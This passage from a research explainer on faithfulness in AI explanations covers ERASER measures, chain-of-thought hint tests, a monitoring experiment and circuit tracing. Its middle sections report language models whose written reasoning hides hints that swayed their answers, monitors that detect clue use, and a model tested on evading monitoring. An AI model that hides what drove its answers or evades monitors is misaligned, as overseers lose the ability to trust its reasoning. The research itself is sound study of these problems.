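LIME had better comprehensiveness on all seven data sets, while attention matched people's choices better on five of them. DeYoung and colleagues see this as a sign that attention can be plausible without being faithful. The results on film reviews support this interpretation. But on the common-sense questions, attention matched people's choices barely better than random scores did. LIME may also have an advantage, because it learns from altered inputs and ERASER tests it on altered inputs.

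A more basic objection is that deleting words produces texts unlike any the model was trained on. Its confidence may fall because the text is unusual, even if it didn't rely on the deleted words. Sara Hooker and colleagues had proposed retraining the model after each deletion, so that its training data includes similarly altered inputs. But the retrained model may use different evidence. If the hospital deleted the scanner entry and retrained its network, the new network could use the illness entry and lose no accuracy. The scanner entry would then seem unimportant, although the original network used nothing else.

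*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how far unfamiliar inputs can distort the scores. The researchers added a component that changes the model's output when it detects that words are missing from a text. On a data set of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score on the task stayed at 58.2. Without this component, LIME scored 0.16. Ordinary models have no such detector, but the result means that a high score alone does not prove faithfulness.

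Researchers can replace words or pixels instead of deleting them, but *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of explanation methods then depends heavily on the replacement. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) likewise concludes that no single treatment of missing features can fully capture a model's behaviour.

### Do measures of faithfulness agree with one another?

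Measures of faithfulness often disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which two measures rank explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Its measures are sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity is the error made when an explanation's importance scores are used to predict changes in the output.

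An invented example shows how a reversal can happen. A model reads the review "not terrible, just boring" and is 80% confident that it is negative. One explanation selects "terrible" and another selects "boring":

| Selected word | Confidence with only that word | Confidence without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| "boring" | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

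Sufficiency favours "terrible", because the word looks very negative without "not". Comprehensiveness favours "boring", because the rest of the review is mild without it. Neither calculation is wrong, since sufficiency measures whether a word is enough for the answer and comprehensiveness measures whether the answer depends on it.

Even measures with the same name can differ. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures sufficiency by whether the model's answer changes, not by how far its confidence falls, and treats *high* sufficiency as good. By this measure, both words in the example are equally sufficient, because the model still classifies the review as negative when given either one alone.

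*DocXEval* (2026) compared faithfulness measures on models that interpret documents. Two of the measures ranked explanation methods much the same way whether they altered 20%, 40% or 60% of the input. This shows that each measure is stable, but not that different measures agree. Two others did not correlate with any of the rest. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, cites earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked best by one measure often came last by another. The review recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

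Researchers still use ERASER's pair of measures. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them because a 2022 comparison by Chan and colleagues found that, compared with four other measures, they favoured more faithful explanations and were efficient to compute. However, that comparison used randomly generated explanations as the less faithful ones, so a measure could pass the test and still fail to show which of two serious explanations is more faithful.

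Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued in 2020 that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation method is instead of asking whether it is faithful or not. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. With a measure of degree, they argued, researchers could tell when an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. Rule-extraction researchers could apply this by publishing agreement on altered inputs alongside ordinary fidelity. For the scanner rule, they would report 100% agreement on real patients and 0% after changing only the scanner entry.

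## Do the same problems arise when a language model explains itself?

Most of the same problems arise, although the explanation takes a different form. A rule set is a second classifier that a researcher fits to a network from outside. A language model can explain its own answer in ordinary sentences, and researchers can also build a simplified copy of its internal parts. The written explanations are easy to read and often convincing, but they may leave out whatever changed the answer. A simplified copy can match the model's output exactly and still work differently inside.

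### Explanations that the model writes

A language model can write its explanation before or after it answers. Reasoning written before the answer is called a chain of thought, and companies now train "reasoning models" to produce long ones. An explanation written afterwards is called post-hoc.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that both kinds favour plausibility over faithfulness because of how language models are trained. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. Both steps teach a model to produce text that resembles good human reasoning, but neither checks the text against the calculation that produced the answer. The paper does not measure the size of the effect.

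*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that plausibility and a measure of faithfulness rose together across the models it tested, though the sample was small and another language model judged the plausibility. Even if larger models write explanations that are better in both respects, a reader might still be unable to tell which convincing ones are faithful.

Many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

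### Testing whether the reasoning mentions a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) changed features of a prompt that should not affect the answer. In one test, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer always came first. This made models give wrong answers more often, and the written reasoning supported those answers without mentioning the pattern.

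Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that judged whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. When option (B) was "plausible", the model chose (B) and wrote that throw-ins are common in football. With the options swapped, it chose (B) again, which now meant "implausible", and wrote that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws. A reader who saw only one explanation would have little reason to doubt it.

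Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a similar test for reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned a hint that had influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that they found it did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Training the models to reach correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off.

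Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each type of hint, which always pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model's answer changed to the one the hint suggested. The score is then

mention rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

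As in the hospital example, where the scanner entry was changed, this evidence comes from altering the input and watching the output. It is stronger than a fidelity score in that respect, but it covers only one possible influence on the answer.

What counted as acknowledging a hint made a large difference to the results. Young used two scoring methods. In one, a language model judged whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. The other first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The table leaves out the sixth type of hint, which moved the suggested answer to position (A) and added no text.

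| Hint | What the prompt claimed | Single judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags in the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
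| Unethical information | Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap between the scoring methods is largest when the hint is a professor's opinion. A model might write that the professor favours (C), work through the problem, and arrive at (C). A phrase search accepts this explanation because it mentions the hint. The judge may reject it because it presents the working, not the professor's opinion, as the basis for the answer. Young reports that the kappa between scoring methods on these hints was as low as 0.06, hardly better than chance agreement.

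The choice of method also changes the ranking of models. These six show the range:

| Model | Single judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by the first method and top by the second. Young did not have people label a sample of cases, so there is no independent check on which method is better. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated and that the judge counted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement. A mention rate therefore means little without the exact wording of the hints and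 the scoring instructions.

The rate also doesn't account for how often a model follows hints. Qwen3.5-27B followed them on 44.6% of hinted questions and Seed-1.6-Flash on 22.4%. According to the single judge, the models failed to acknowledge the hint in 31.7% and 60.3% of those cases, respectively. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives a rate of unacknowledged influence of roughly 14% of hinted questions for both. Hidden influence is therefore about equal cause for concern in either model, despite the large difference in their mention rates.

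Every hint in Young's study was wrong, so the results may not apply to helpful hints. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Similarly, some extracted trees matched a network well on one kind of case and poorly on another.

Users may see even fewer acknowledgements, because many products show only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but final answers are usually short summaries, so brevity could account for much of the gap.

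*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks even without inserted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and changes its argument to fit. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but still not entirely so.

### Can unfaithful reasoning still be informative?

Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness, because any short text must omit much of a large model's calculation. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed a hint test counted as faithful on other measures. As with extracted rules, though, an omission matters more when the missing part is what changed the answer.

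METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives a different reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025). It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work that a model cannot do without writing out steps. A model can act on a clue such as "a professor says the answer is (A)" without writing anything down, but if it needs several written steps to use a clue, those steps should appear in the text.

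METR first repeated an earlier hint test by Anthropic, Claude's developer, and got the same results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet within the margin of error. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems that have whole-number answers, to rule out lucky guesses, and kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. It also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One hid the answer in a calculation inside a software update, while another required the model to solve a brainteaser from an email and add four. For each clue, METR estimated how confidently the model could find the answer without writing out its reasoning. The three clues taken from Anthropic's test were all so easy that the models needed no written steps.

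METR also relaxed the standard for faithfulness, so that reasoning passed if the model mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims it saw 8 times 2 in a dream and then adds 7. Its reasoning passes the relaxed standard because it shows the calculation, but fails the strict one because it gives a false source.

METR found only three plausible failures of the relaxed standard in 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning. By the strict standard, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. So the reasoning usually showed what the model had calculated, but less reliably showed where the numbers came from.

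METR then tested whether a monitor could tell that a model had used a clue. The monitor, another language model, saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. Even for clues that needed no written reasoning, it detected their use 99% of the time on average. The choice of problems may explain part of this success, since the runs with clues used problems that the model could not solve, while the others used problems that it sometimes could.

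The monitor's 96.2% specificity would also be a practical difficulty if the behaviour of interest were rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 runs involve a clue. The monitor would catch about 99 of them, but it would also flag 3.8% of the other 99,900, or about 3,800, so only about one alarm in 40 would be real. Investigators would spend most of their time on false alarms because of the same problem of unequal classes that affected fidelity scores.

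METR and the researchers who use hint tests disagree less about the results than about which influences matter. METR is mainly concerned with complex behaviour such as planning sabotage, which probably requires written reasoning. Its argument is much less reassuring for an auditor checking for a simple bias, such as deferring to the user's apparent beliefs, because a model can act on that bias without mentioning it. METR also assumes that models will not learn to leave revealing steps out of their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its newest model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

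Hint tests can also stop working if a model rarely follows the hints, because few cases remain to score. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic as calling its existing tests less informative for Claude Opus 4 for this reason, but disputes that such tests are obsolete.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Counterfactual simulatability is the closest modern equivalent of fidelity for written explanations. It measures how well a reader can use a model's explanation to predict its answers to related questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model's explanation that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals do. A reader would then expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, it is correct, but its explanation has misled the reader about the model.

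As with fidelity, the reader's prediction has to match the model's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a language model as the reader and instructs it not to assume that the model being explained will answer correctly. A reader who knows the subject can still predict many answers without an explanation, so researchers compare predictions made with and without one.

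Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this comparison with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 had answered the follow-up. In a second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Hong and Roth wrote follow-ups in seven ways, such as replacing "all" with "some", adding background facts or asking a language model for a variation.

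| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

With 100 predictions of each type, the improvement is about 15 extra correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. People's confidence rose far more. That may have come partly from considering the questions a second time, but the rise is still what we would expect if the explanations were more plausible than useful. On follow-ups that changed an assumption in the original question, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

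The participants' notes show one way explanations misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred from this that the model would judge police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth call such explanations "persuasive but not diagnostic".

Language models that took the readers' place gained much more from the explanations, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may reflect fewer refusals. They also matched the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time, so their gains are poor evidence that people would benefit.

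Other experiments in 2026 gave conflicting results on whether explanations help even a machine reader. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations gave useful information about every model tested, including some that an outside observer would lack. Its examples include the diagnosis of heart disease, one of the tasks that Craven and Shavlik had used for TREPAN. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that the ordinary explanations of two models helped none of five machine readers. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, they wrote confident, specific predictions about their own behaviour that were often wrong. These predictions helped weak readers but misled strong ones.

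The difference in tasks may explain much of this conflict. A patient's record has a fixed list of features, and an explanation can cover which of them matter and in which direction. It is harder to say in a few sentences what would have prevented an odd mistake in a long conversation.

Better writing doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gave a machine reader the passage that had most influenced a model's answer. Having a language model rewrite that passage in more fluent prose helped very little, while quoting the relevant sentence in a fixed template helped considerably more, so the information in an explanation apparently mattered more than its style.

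### Simplified copies of the model's internals

Some researchers simplify the model's calculations directly instead of relying on its own account. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues did this for language models made by Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A transformer has attention layers and layers that process each position in the text separately. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the second kind with "features", artificial units trained so that only a few are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or the first letter of a word.

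Their largest copy of a small 18-layer model chose the same next token (a word or part of one) as the original on 50% of test prompts. Chance agreement is much less of a concern here than in a two-class task, because the model chooses from thousands of tokens. But the test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the score doesn't measure whether the copy repeats the original's mistakes. Excluding the easy predictions probably also made agreement lower than it would be on ordinary text.

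To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a closer copy of the model, which adds back everything the features failed to reproduce and fixes attention at the original's values. This construction guarantees that the copy's output matches the original's exactly, and Ameisen and colleagues state that the match does not show that the two use the same mechanisms.

They therefore tested faithfulness separately by changing features and comparing the effects. The influence of one feature on another in the copy correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the results were similar one layer later (about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. So the copy is more reliable for short chains of cause and effect than for long ones.

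The full diagram of influences for a prompt is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues delete its less important parts. They measure what is left with a completeness score, which reflects how much of the influence in the diagram comes from features and not from unexplained errors. One prompt, which asks for an acronym, shows the cost:

| Features and other nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
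| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Craven gave TREPAN's users the same choice when he plotted fidelity against tree size. The difference is that even 27 connected nodes describe how the language model handled only one prompt.

Making the diagram easier to read can make it less faithful. To complete "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to…", one version of the copy uses a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen activate one another. The version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer merges these steps into one. It shortens the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3, but if the original model builds up its answer gradually, the shorter diagram does not show this.

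The diagrams also leave out what determines where the model directs its attention. When asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, the model chose 1945, which was option (B). The diagram traced this choice mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate further to find features that seem to respond to the correct option.

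### Rules for attention

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, returned to if-then rules to describe this missing part, and cite the 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues among their predecessors. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and looked for three types of rule:

- A skip-gram rule promotes an output when one item follows another at any distance. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
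- An absence rule suppresses the output. If the city is Montreal, "English" becomes less likely.
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears.

Friedman and colleagues scored the skip-gram rules by how well they predicted when a feature was active. They say that about 100 rules per feature approximate most features well, although features in higher layers needed more rules and still scored lower. The test was fairly easy because it compared equal numbers of texts that activated a feature most strongly and texts that did not activate it at all, leaving out weak activations. False alarms would matter more in ordinary text, where a given feature is usually inactive.

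They also set precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, to 1 for any rule that makes no positive predictions. The rule "never active" would therefore have perfect precision, much as "always no" had high fidelity in the earlier example. Reporting recall, the share of active cases that the rules find, reveals the problem because "never active" finds none of them.

People who look only at examples that activate a feature can miss absence rules. One feature seemed to mark the ends of web addresses, but the word "twitter" suppressed it. Friedman and colleagues confirmed this kind of effect in the first layer by adding one to four copies of the suppressing word to texts. Each copy lowered the activation further. Their estimates of how many features have such an exception range from over a quarter to a majority in different parts of the paper.

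At 100 rules per feature, comprehensibility is again a problem. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, so describing the sample alone would take about 1.4 million rules. SUBSET's 300 or so rules had seemed too many to Towell and Shavlik. A researcher can still read the 100 rules for one feature, but nobody could read the whole set to understand GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

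### Where the comparison with rule sets breaks down

A rule set gives an answer for each input it covers, so a program can calculate its fidelity. With a written explanation, a reader has to work out how the model would answer each new question, so simulatability depends on the reader as well as the explanation. This is how the same text could help weak readers and mislead strong ones. For open-ended tasks, even a perfect reader may be unable to predict the output. For example, a reader who is told that a model's news summaries always include the key event can expect a summary of an Olympic opening ceremony to mention the ceremony, but cannot predict the wording.

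Written reasoning can also help produce the answer it explains, whereas TREPAN's tree had no effect on its network. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested for this influence by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them, then checking whether the model's answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the text. Young reports that the effect varied substantially between tasks, so a model may depend on its written reasoning for some answers but not others.

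A model that depends on its written steps may be easier to inspect, but training can change both the steps and how much the model depends on them. In the 1990s, researchers could improve an extraction method without altering the network, whereas training a language model to write better explanations changes the model being explained. It may also teach the model to satisfy the test without making its explanations more faithful.

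Lyu and colleagues (2023) proposed a way around this for some problems. The language model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program produces the answer. The program is therefore a faithful account of how the answer follows from the translation. This resembles using an extracted rule set in place of the network. The method doesn't explain why the model translated the question as it did, and it doesn't work for questions that can't be expressed as a program.
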